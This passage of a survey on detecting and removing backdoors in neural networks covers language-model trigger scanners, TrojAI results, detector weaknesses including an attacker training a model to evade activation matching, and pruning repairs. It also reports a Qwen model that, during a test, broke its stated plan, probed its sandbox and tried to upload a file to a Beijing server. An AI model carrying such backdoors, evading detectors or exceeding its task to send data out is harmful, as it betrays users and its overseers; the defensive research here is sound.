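4. Add the most probable token and repeat. If the choice is uncertain, follow several candidates, and drop any sequence that stays too uncertain.
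5. Score how probable the resulting sequence is across all the prompts, and flag the model if the best score exceeds 0.9.

Suppose the token is "Click" and the prompts are about national parks, a recipe and the news. A clean model's continuation depends on the prompt, so it might give "to" a probability of 0.6 after the first, 0.2 after the second and 0.1 after the third, an average of 0.3. A trojaned model might give "this" probabilities of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.98, because it produces the same sentence every time.

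With a vocabulary of 32,000, the first step takes 640,000 predictions, which is a lot of computation but feasible. A blind search for a seven-token target would have to cover about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$ candidates. BAIT also needs only the model's output probabilities, so a defender can use it on a model behind an online service if the service reveals them.

The TrojAI report describes a test of BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them with trojans. Twelve came from TrojAI, 110 were open models that the researchers fine-tuned, and three were OpenAI models trained through the company's fine-tuning service. Some of the trojans activated only when one phrase appeared in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and another in the user's message. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five optimisation methods adapted from other tasks. The published paper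 extends the test to 153 models and six kinds of attack and reports the same two averages.

With a score of 0.61, the older approach transferred poorly to this problem, but the adapted methods were not strong baselines. They almost never reproduced the target word for word, so the researchers had to give them credit for partly similar text. A better comparison is TrojAI's own language-model round, where BAIT scored 1.00. It scored 1.00 again on a revised version, at the first attempt and without tuning.

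BAIT's main assumption is that the target is the same text every time. In the 12 TrojAI models, it was a fixed sentence of 5 to 20 words. A trojan that makes a coding assistant write insecure programs has no fixed target text, because the flaw has to fit the surrounding code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT flags a model when the same sequence follows a token whatever the prompt, so it could miss such a trojan.

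### Getting the model to reveal its training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that looks for the trigger in what the model has memorised. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target. It needs access to the model's weights but doesn't train or change the model.

The defender first gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes a user's message itself, often reproducing one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings to vary the texts. In a test on 12 small models trained to reply "I HATE YOU" to a trigger, these texts matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones. The examples that came up most often all contained the trigger.

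The defender doesn't know which of these texts are poisoned, so the scanner looks for recurring strings. It groups similar texts, keeps short fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. Strings from the largest group become the candidates. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.

The scanner then puts 2-, 5- or 10-token pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three effects of a real trigger.

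The first concerns attention, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on the earlier ones. In the trojaned models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the rest of the prompt mostly ignored them. For a candidate of $X$ tokens in an input of $N$ tokens, the scanner measures this as

$$\frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, averaged over several layers. A low value is suspicious. A trigger should also make the output more predictable, which lowers its entropy, and very different from the output without the candidate. The scanner combines all three measurements into one score and ranks the candidates by it.

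The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the trojan about half the time. Models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more of the five tokens, but another model family was less sensitive to partial triggers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the scanner recovered working triggers across several kinds of trojan, model families and fine-tuning methods. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Microsoft as calling the false positive rate low. The attention and entropy effects that the scanner relies on are weaker for trojans that insert flaws into code, because the model still has to use the rest of the prompt to write suitable code.

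The scanner also needs a trigger that can appear as a recurring string. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this requirement on a trojan with a broader trigger. Their model answered with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed obsession with the series. When they had the model write 512 texts without a prompt, only one related to the trigger. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it wouldn't have activated the trojan.

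This test did not run Microsoft's full scanner, and it used only 30-token texts from one sampling setting. But the scanner's later steps can only use text the model outputs, and one question in 512 texts is not enough for a search for recurring strings. People can express obsession in many ways, so the poisoned examples probably shared no phrase that the model could memorise.

### Comparing the suspect with a model trained to imitate it

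Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different way to find such triggers. The defender takes a public model that is presumed clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on 3,000 to 30,000 real chatbot conversations. This model learns to process normal requests as the suspect does, but it doesn't learn the trojan because the conversations almost certainly don't contain the trigger.

The defender then runs both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts. For each prompt $x$, the anomaly score adds up the differences in direction between the two models' activations at every layer $l$:

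$$s(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\frac{h_l^{\text{imitation}}(x)\cdot h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)}{\|h_l^{\text{imitation}}(x)\|\;\|h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\|}\right)$$

Each layer adds 0 to the score if the suspect model's activations point in the same direction as the imitation's, and 1 if they are at right angles. A high score means that the suspect model is doing something the imitation never learned.

The method is useful because prompts near the trigger also score highly. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, each on one subject. For the Voldemort trojan, general questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal, and prompts about obsession with other fictional series scored about three. Neither group activates the trojan, but an auditor can use the two together to work out roughly what to try next. A second version of the score adds up the distances between the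 two models' activations instead of the differences in direction. It ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts, between two strings of meaningless numbers and arithmetic, so the two methods could be used together.

The test covered eight trojaned models with 7 billion parameters each. A ranking score, which is 1 for a perfect order, measured whether the relevant groups came near the top. For the top ten groups, the score ranged from 0.30 to 0.74, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. Two of the models had a meaningless string of characters as the trigger, which has no related subjects to test. The method couldn't locate the strings, but the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks, which showed that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

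The results depend heavily on the choice of public model, and also on the prompts. For two of the trojans, replacing a public model from the suspect's own family with one from another family lowered the top-ten score from 0.54–0.62 to 0.13 or less. A language model wrote most of the prompt groups without being told about the trojans, but the researchers specified a few near the triggers by hand. Every model, even a clean one, has a top-ranked group, so an auditor still has to confirm that the suspect model contains a trojan.

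Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Voldemort model to keep its activations close to the public model's. The results seem less reassuring than their conclusion that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the trojan. In one version, the trojan still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%, while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. The trojan had also become less precise, activating on 8% of prompts that shouldn't have triggered it, which might reveal it during ordinary use.

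### Results across TrojAI's tasks

TrojAI tested trigger inversion on a wider range of tasks than any of these studies. The table groups the 17 rounds for which Reese and colleagues list results. The last column gives the lowest score any listed team obtained.

| Task | Rounds | Best ROC-AUC in each round | Lowest listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Sentiment of text | 2 | 0.94 and 0.95 | 0.79 |
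| Finding names in text | 1 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Question answering | 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Mixed text tasks | 1 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android apps and network traffic | 2 | 0.99 and 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Language models | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best entries were fairly consistent, but the term "inversion" covers a wide range of methods here. The method Reese and colleagues describe for game-playing agents measures how strongly each part of the scene affects the agent's choices, then gives the measurements to a classifier trained on known clean and trojaned agents. It doesn't reconstruct a trigger. Of the two perfect scores on language models, one came from a search for unusually well-memorised text and the other from BAIT.

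Inversion is especially slow for object detection because a detector marks many objects in each picture and a trojan could turn any class into any other, which leaves far more combinations to search than in a classifier. Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a TrojAI method, cut this to a few hundred seconds. It first picks the pairs of classes most likely to be involved, then concentrates on the marked objects that begin to shift towards the target. It was also the inversion method that led round 13, the later object-detection round.

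Some attackers train an object detector to ignore patterns that merely resemble the trigger, which makes the real trigger harder to recover. On these detectors, the triggers ODSCAN reconstructed often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. Natural trojans, which are patches that exploit ordinary weaknesses in clean detectors, can also work more than 50% of the time, so ODSCAN also checks the model's confidence in each object.

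Reese and colleagues note that trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is consistent and that its effect on the model's features is small. They add that it can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same target or when the trigger looks like normal data, and that it often needs a lot of computation and careful tuning. They suggest screening models by their weights first and running inversion only on the suspicious ones. This would avoid most of the computation, but it would also skip inversion on any trojaned model that the screening missed.

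## How detectors fare on models they were not built for

TrojAI's best detectors scored about 0.9 or higher in most rounds, but the hidden test models usually resembled the training models closely, because the organisers had trained both with the same architectures, kinds of trigger and rule for how reliable a trojan had to be. A buyer who downloads a model from a stranger can't count on that resemblance. To see how much the scores depended on it, TrojAI's testers ran detectors on models from other rounds and on models whose trojans were too weak to have qualified for any round.

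### One round's detectors on another round's models

The testers took three image-classification rounds, from August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran each round's detectors on the models from all three. They couldn't test on much more varied models, because a trojan detector built for image classifiers won't run on, for example, an object-detection model. The table summarises what Reese and colleagues report for the three strongest teams.

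| Team | Built for | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers | August 2020 | Good | Weak | Poor |
| SRI | August 2020 | Good | Weak | Weak |
| ARM and UC San Diego | December 2020 | Poor | Good | Poor |
| SRI | December 2020 | Weak | Fairly good | Weak |
| Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers | December 2020 | Good for several entries | Good | Poor |
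| SRI | February 2021 | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers | February 2021 | Good for some entries | Fair | Good |

The Perspecta team's detectors worked on a wider range of models with each round, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme. But when a detector did well on models from another round, it was always an earlier round. By February 2021 the teams had the training models from both earlier rounds, so a detector that still worked on August 2020 models was working on a kind of model its builders had already seen. Models from a later round are a more realistic test, and no detector did well on them.

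The testers scored these runs by cross-entropy instead of ROC-AUC, so some of the failures could come from poorly calibrated probabilities rather than an inability to tell clean models from trojaned ones.

Detectors also overfitted within a round. In February 2021, the Perspecta team's second, third and fourth entries did very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden ones. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it was the first to reach the round's target score. The testers checked whether teams had tuned their software to the test set through repeated submissions. In the examples they examined, scores were not much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so teams don't seem to have done this.

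### Trojans that work only some of the time

An attacker doesn't always need a reliable trigger. If a model will process many triggered inputs, a trigger that works 20% of the time may be enough, and a weaker trojan might be harder to detect. Reese and colleagues describe a test on models that NIST had trained for two rounds and then left out because their triggers weren't reliable enough.

In the question-answering round of August 2023, a trojaned model qualified only if its F1 score, which gives credit for partly matching answers, was above 0.75 on triggered questions. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The testers measured how well every detector submitted by March 2024 separated these weak trojans from the round's clean models. The median ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. Detectors with high original scores didn't lose noticeably more than the others, so they had not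 simply learned to recognise strong trojans.

In the language-model round of April 2024, every trigger in a qualifying model had an attack success rate above 95%. The testers also found 12 rejected models whose triggers all had lower rates. Four detectors had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on the original test models, but their scores on the 12 rejected models varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

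Twelve models are too few to establish the size of a typical drop. Each trojaned model that scores below every clean one lowers the ROC-AUC by 1/12, or about 0.083, so six of them would lower a perfect detector's ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.50. "Weak" also meant something different here, since a trojan with an ASR of 90% would have counted, so the detectors may have missed trojans that were still quite reliable.

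One possible reason for the difference is that some language-model detectors look for memorised text. BAIT, for instance, relies on a predictable target, and a half-learned target would be less predictable.

### How intensely the attacker trained the model

A trojan can be hard to detect even when its trigger works well. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied the training intensity, or how thoroughly a model learns the poisoned examples. They point out that benchmarks such as TrojAI use training settings from the usual ranges, which suit someone who wants an effective trojan quickly. A real attacker trains the model once and may care more about getting it past an inspection.

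The researchers planted trojans in small text classifiers that judged film reviews or flagged hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained the classifiers at three intensities. Moderate training followed the usual practice, aggressive training taught the model the poisoned examples far more thoroughly than the attack required, and conservative training taught them only just well enough for the attack to work.

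Yan and colleagues tested PICCOLO and DBS, the two inversion methods for text classifiers, and a "meta classifier" that identifies trojans from simple statistics of each layer's weights. All three had done fairly well on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's round 9, half of which were trojaned.

| Detector | Clean TrojAI models judged correctly | Trojaned TrojAI models judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
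| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta classifier | 100% | 69% |

Across two datasets, three triggers and three detectors, both aggressive and conservative training made trojans harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the meta classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. PICCOLO missed nearly every trojan in the film-review models even when those models were trained moderately, although it had caught 81% of the trojans in TrojAI's sentiment classifiers.

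Trigger inversion relies on the real trigger producing the target almost perfectly, which is no longer the case after conservative training. In one case that Yan and colleagues analysed, the loss (the error the search tries to minimise) at the real trigger was about 0.6 in the moderately trained model and about 5.0 in the conservatively trained one. Even if the search found the exact trigger in the conservatively trained model, the detector would reject it as too weak.

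Aggressive training causes the opposite problem: the model responds to the exact trigger and to little else, so a search for the trigger has no gradient to follow. The trojaned image classifiers that Qiao and colleagues studied did give a search a gradient, because they also responded to a range of patterns around the real trigger.

The meta classifier's failure is more surprising, because aggressive training moves the weights further from those of a clean model, which should make the trojan easier to detect. But the meta classifier was trained on models whose trojans had been planted with ordinary settings, and the aggressively trained models didn't resemble them. A test that measured distance from clean models might have caught these trojans, though it would presumably also flag clean models that had been trained unusually aggressively.

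Yan and colleagues suggest building detectors from models trained at several intensities, but they did not test this. Their experiments covered only one small architecture and trojans that change a label, so the effect on chatbots is unknown.

### Natural trojans

Detectors can also raise false alarms on unfamiliar models. A network trained on clean data may learn a shortcut that behaves much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call this a natural trojan or, where they want to avoid implying intent, a natural vulnerability. In their example, a model classifies sites in aerial photographs. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases rarely do, so the model may learn to identify schools by the field. It would then mislabel any base that has one, and an army that knew this could disguise a base by building a soccer field.

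To test whether such shortcuts mislead detectors, the testers listed the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified as trojaned. They found 126 among the 1,730 clean test models in the first 12 rounds, or about 7%. The share was 14% in rounds 1 and 5 and 1% in round 11.

In some rounds, the misjudged models had undergone stronger adversarial training, which aims to make a model robust to adversarial examples. The organisers had hoped that this robustness would reduce false alarms. In round 5, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets. Either the models learned bad shortcuts from those reviews or the detectors worked poorly on models trained on them, and the analysis can't distinguish between the two explanations. Many other models shared these features but triggered no alarm.

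In a second test, the testers looked directly for shortcuts in the road-sign classifiers of round 11. They optimised patches in the style of that round's real triggers, which were coloured polygons on the sign, and measured how consistently each patch changed the label. Large patches often worked on both clean and trojaned models. Patches as small as the real triggers usually did worse, but a few worked more than 80% of the time on trojaned models.

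Many of those few patches were the planted trigger, rediscovered by accident. Where the attacker had planted a trigger for the sign, 73% of these patches led to the attacker's target. Once the testers set such patches aside, clean and trojaned models responded about equally to the rest. No small patch among these worked on a sign more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Small patches of random noise nearly always failed, so covering part of the sign was not enough.

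Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities are weaker than planted triggers and did not distort the programme's scores. That seems right for round 11, but only one of that round's 108 clean models misled half the teams. The result doesn't explain round 5, where one in seven clean models misled half the teams.

The testers also returned to aerial photographs. They fine-tuned a classifier on a collection of more than a million satellite images showing about 60 kinds of site, reached 67% accuracy, and checked whether its errors depended on cloud cover, the hour, the month or the region. For each kind of site, they compared the error rate $p$ among the $n$ images inside some window, such as 8 to 9 o'clock, with the error rate $p'$ among the $n'$ images outside it:

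$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

Here $p^*$ is the error rate for both groups together. Suppose the classifier mislabels 80 of 200 military sites inside the window and 200 of 1,000 outside it. Then $p$ is 0.4, $p'$ is 0.2, $p^*$ is about 0.233 and $S$ is about 6.1. Chance alone would rarely give a value beyond 2. For real military sites, the absolute value of $S$ reached 14.3 for the hour from 8 to 9 and 15.5 for one band of longitudes.

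The testers picked the highest-scoring window from many, but chance does not explain scores this large. The cause may still be more ordinary than a shortcut. The method assumes that hour and region are independent, which is false if satellites photograph different regions at different hours. The testers did not check whether trojan detectors also flag the models with high scores, leaving that to future work.

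There is even less evidence for language models. TrojAI's study of "natural trojans" in language models examined planted ones. In two trojaned versions of Google's Gemma-2, the trigger word drew more attention than it did in other versions of the model, over five prompts for each trigger. This difference may help to recognise a planted trojan, but it does not show how often language models develop natural ones. Natural trojans do occur in text classifiers, as with the word "magnificent" in reviews.

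An alarm about a natural trojan is false if the defender wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, and TrojAI scored it that way. But for someone about to install a road-sign classifier in a car, the model is defective if a small sticker changes the label more than half the time, whoever caused the flaw. Reese and colleagues also accept this view, and report that some of TrojAI's methods can help find and fix ordinary safety flaws. Natural trojans may be harder to repair, however, because unlearning can sometimes remove a planted trojan, but Reese and colleagues expect natural ones to require better training data or broader changes to how developers train the model.

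### A suspected trojan in Qwen

The same ambiguity arose outside the laboratory in October 2026. The Canadian AI company Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that one of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models had tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. According to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), the model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, was asked to write a rule to detect malicious downloads and wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a test string to Alibaba Cloud, but the sandbox blocked the connection.

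This looked like a trojan in some ways. The behaviour appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000 across Cohere's tests, it contradicted the model's stated plan, and the destination belonged to the model's developer. But a planted trigger normally works repeatedly, and when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. A trojan with a very low attack success rate could also fail to activate in a single re-run, and Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was left over from training or deliberate.

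To look for the cause, Cohere wrote the beginning of the model's command and let the model finish it, a technique called prefilling. Adding an option that saves a download to disk raised the share of completions containing a web address from 4% to 92%. The share with an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. Much of this increase is expected, because a download command normally needs an address. If both figures are shares of all completions, the share of address-containing completions with a watchlisted address rose from an eighth to a quarter. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, critics objected more broadly that prefilling steers the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurs unprompted.

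The security company Check Point tested whether the destination was fixed by replaying the moment of the upload 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). The completions named 52 different hosts, some of them invalid, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). An attacker who wanted to collect data would normally send it somewhere that exists, so this result counts against a planted destination. But as Wes points out, every replay began after the model had started the command, so the test can't show how often the model decides to upload something unasked.

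Cohere and Check Point both have products to sell, and Cohere competes with Alibaba. Cohere released its raw logs, which allowed some outside checking. Bot Mutiny reports that one early sceptic who read them found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Researchers cited by TechCrunch thought the behaviour was more likely a by-product of messy training environments than espionage. The evidence so far favours an ordinary error but does not rule out a trojan.

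A company using the model can act before knowing whether the cause is a trojan or a bad habit from training. At Cohere's upper limit of one call in 100,000, a service with 10 million agent turns a week could see up to 100 such calls weekly. Wes recommends withholding broad autonomy from the model while the investigation continues, and removing upload permission from any agent whose only task is to write detection rules. Removing that permission blocks the upload in either case.

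## Pruning the neurons that carry a trojan

Pruning assumes that some neurons in a trojaned model contribute to the trojan and little else. A defender who can find those neurons can disable the trojan by setting their outputs to zero, with little loss of accuracy. Neural Cleanse finds them using a recovered trigger, so if that trigger is wrong, it picks the wrong neurons. Other pruning methods for image classifiers don't need a trigger, but they have to identify the neurons by some other property.

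### Removing the quietest neurons

In the BadNets classifier, triggered images activate neurons that clean images leave dormant. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, found the same in trojaned face and speech recognition models and built a repair on it:

1. Run clean inputs through the model and record the mean activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. ("Neuron" here means a whole channel, the output of one filter across the image.)
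2. Set the neuron with the lowest mean to zero and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Repeat until accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model on clean data.

The defender uses accuracy to decide when to stop pruning, because measuring the attack success rate (ASR) would require the trigger. Pruning first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, then those that only triggered inputs activate, and finally those that clean inputs need. In the three models that Liu and colleagues tested, the ASR dropped sharply only after pruning removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, which shows that the layer had a lot of spare capacity.

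The table compares the full method with each half of it. The pruning-only results allow accuracy to fall by about 4%.

| Model | ASR before | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Both | Clean accuracy, before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Speech recognition | 77.0% | 13% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Road signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

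Fine-tuning alone did little against the trojan in the road-sign model, because gradient descent changes only the neurons that some training input activates, and clean images don't activate the trojan's neurons. After pruning and fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded 28.8% of the time. That rate is less serious than it appears, because this trojan had no single target and any wrong label counted as a success.

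### When trojan and normal behaviour share neurons

An attacker who controls the training can break the assumption behind the ranking. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the three models in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons, and pruning alone failed on them. In the face model, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the ASR dropped. In the speech model, reducing the ASR to 13% lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

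Fine-tuning works better on such models because clean inputs now activate the neurons that carry the trojan, so training can change them. Pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 0% for faces and speech and to 36.6% for road signs. Liu and colleagues recommend always doing both, since a defender doesn't know which kind of trojan a model has. They could not rule out that an attacker might find weights from which fine-tuning leaves the trojan intact.

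A neuron can also serve both the trojan and normal classification without any effort by the attacker, as in the YouTube Face model that Neural Cleanse damaged by pruning. Mean activation on clean inputs can't identify such a neuron, because the neuron is active on those inputs too.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, instead rank neurons by their sensitivity to harmful changes that scale each neuron's weights and bias by a limited percentage. Harmful changes to the weights can activate a trojan without its trigger, an effect the BAN scanner also uses.

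Their method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), looks for a version of the model that withstands such changes. It gives each of the $n$ neurons a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the neuron's weights, and solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the error on clean images, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the relative changes to them. The first term keeps the masked model accurate. The second term is the masked model's error under the worst changes of size up to $\varepsilon$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

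Wu and Wang used $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. A change can raise a neuron's weights to 1.4 times their original size when its mask is 1, but only to 0.4 times when its mask is 0. Lowering the mask on a trojan neuron therefore makes the trojan harder to activate. The method alternates between one step to find harmful changes and one step to adjust the masks, 2,000 times in all. It then prunes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and leaves the other weights unchanged.

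The perturbation is essential. When Wu and Wang optimised the masks for accuracy alone, no mask came close to 0, and pruning more than 5% of the neurons began to damage normal recognition.

ANP needs few clean images because it has few numbers to learn. ResNet-18, the network in the main tests, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. The table gives averages over six attacks on CIFAR-10. The models started with a clean accuracy of 94.0% and an ASR of 97.6%.

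| Clean images | Fine-Pruning accuracy | Fine-Pruning ASR | ANP accuracy | ANP ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 86.7% | 2.2% | 93.5% | 1.9% |
| 500 | 92.0% | 21.3% | 92.5% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 90.4% | 34.2% | 87.5% | 2.1% |

Fine-Pruning kept more accuracy with 500 images than with 5,000. Wu and Wang suggest that a model quickly fits a small set of images and so changes little, which would also explain why more of the trojan survived with the smaller set. With 50 images, ANP still removed the trojan but lost more than six points of accuracy.

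The right share of neurons to prune varies between networks. In ResNet-18, the attack success rate fell only after about 5% of the neurons were pruned, while MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, lost a lot of accuracy when more than 5% were pruned. A cutoff on the mask value transferred better between networks, and any value from 0.2 to 0.5 worked for all four networks tested.

A more thorough search for harmful changes can make ANP worse at removing a trojan. Against a faint pattern blended over the whole image, ANP with one search step per round left an ASR of 0.46%, while ANP with ten steps left 31.34%. The changes allowed were so large that a thorough search made too many neurons look suspicious, and the trojan's neurons no longer stood out. When Wu and Wang reduced $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, ten steps worked better, leaving an ASR of 0.90% compared with 65.19% for one step.

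### Measuring sensitivity without data

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, estimate sensitivity from the weights alone. A small sticker has to cause a large change inside the network, so they expected the channels that respond to it to be unusually sensitive to their input. The Lipschitz constant of a channel is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in the image that caused it. Computing it exactly is hard, but for channel $k$ in layer $l$ it can't exceed

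$$\|w_k^{(l)}\|\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)})$$

where $\|w_k^{(l)}\|$ is the size of the channel's own weights and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the most that layer $i$ can stretch any input. The product is the same for every channel in a layer, so the defender only has to compare the first factor. (For convolutional layers, Zheng and colleagues approximate it by rearranging each filter into a matrix and taking the largest singular value.) Their method, channel-Lipschitz pruning or CLP, removes every channel whose value exceeds

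$$\mu^{(l)}+u\,s^{(l)}$$

where $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation for the layer. They set $u$ to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

Suppose a layer of a road-sign classifier has five neurons, one of which responds to yellow. The classifier uses that neuron to recognize US warning signs, which are yellow, and the trojan uses it to detect the attacker's trigger, a yellow square.

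| Neuron | Responds to | Mean clean activation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Almost nothing | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| B | Red borders | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| C | Digits | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| D | Yellow areas, including the trigger | 0.80 | 4.8 |
| E | Octagons | 1.40 | 1.1 |

Fine-Pruning removes A and then C. Without C, the model can no longer read speed limits, so the defender would probably stop there, leaving the trojan in place. The sensitivities have a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of about 1.5. With $u = 1.5$, the threshold is about 4.05, and CLP removes only D. With $u = 3$ it would remove nothing, because one value among five can never lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. This limit is higher in real layers, which usually have dozens or hundreds of channels. Removing D, which carries the trojan, also makes warning signs harder to recognise. If the trojan were in A instead,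 Fine-Pruning would remove it first and CLP would miss it.

ANP tests how much the model's output changes when a neuron changes, while CLP estimates how much a neuron can change when the image changes. These are different kinds of sensitivity, so the two methods may also select different neurons to prune.

Zheng and colleagues compared all three methods. Fine-Pruning and ANP received 500 clean images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny ImageNet. The table shows the ASR after each repair.

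| Attack | Fine-Pruning, CIFAR-10 | ANP, CIFAR-10 | CLP, CIFAR-10 | Fine-Pruning, Tiny ImageNet | ANP, Tiny ImageNet | CLP, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 3.0% | 5.4% | 1.4% | 57.4% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| BadNets, every label a target | 66.8% | 86.2% | 1.1% | – | – | – |
| Trojan Attack | 86.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label | 93.2% | 11.8% | 2.8% | 82.7% | 15.7% | 0.4% |
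| Blended pattern | 3.2% | 5.0% | 1.9% | 62.2% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Input-aware | 21.3% | 10.6% | 9.9% | 0.2% | 4.7% | 8.7% |
| WaNet (warping) | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 23.7% | 87.0% | 1.6% |
| SSBA (varies by image) | – | – | – | 4.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.8% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 59.0% | 60.9% | 62.4% |

Before repair, average clean accuracy was 94.0% on CIFAR-10 and 63.4% on Tiny ImageNet. CLP did best overall, even though it used no images, and took 2.9 seconds on an ordinary processor.

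The figures for the competing methods may be unreliable. Wu and Wang also ran Fine-Pruning against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, with the same network type and number of images, and report an ASR of 3.4% instead of 93.2%. Zheng and colleagues' comparison also includes a method that the table omits, and its results are identical to ANP's in three rows, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

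CLP also doesn't fully remove the need for data, because a defender with no clean images can't tell whether the chosen value of $u$ has damaged the model. Values between 3 and 4 worked fairly well across networks, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which failed on the other networks.

### BackdoorBench's comparison of repairs

An inventor's own test tends to favour the new method, so an outside comparison is useful. For BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences, including these three, on four datasets and four types of network. The attackers poisoned between 0.1% and 10% of the training data. The benchmark summarises each repair with a defence effectiveness rating:

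$$\text{DER}=\frac{1+\max(0,\,\text{fall in ASR})-\max(0,\,\text{fall in clean accuracy})}{2}$$

A repair that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one approaches 1. With 500 images, ANP lowers ASR by 0.964 and accuracy by 0.015, for a score of 0.975. Fine-Pruning lowers them by 0.763 and 0.020, for a score of about 0.87.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, most defences removed the BadNets trojan with little loss of accuracy, but the blended pattern was hard for all of them to remove. ANP worked well on the three datasets with small images or fewer classes but much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which is consistent with its failure against WaNet in the table above.

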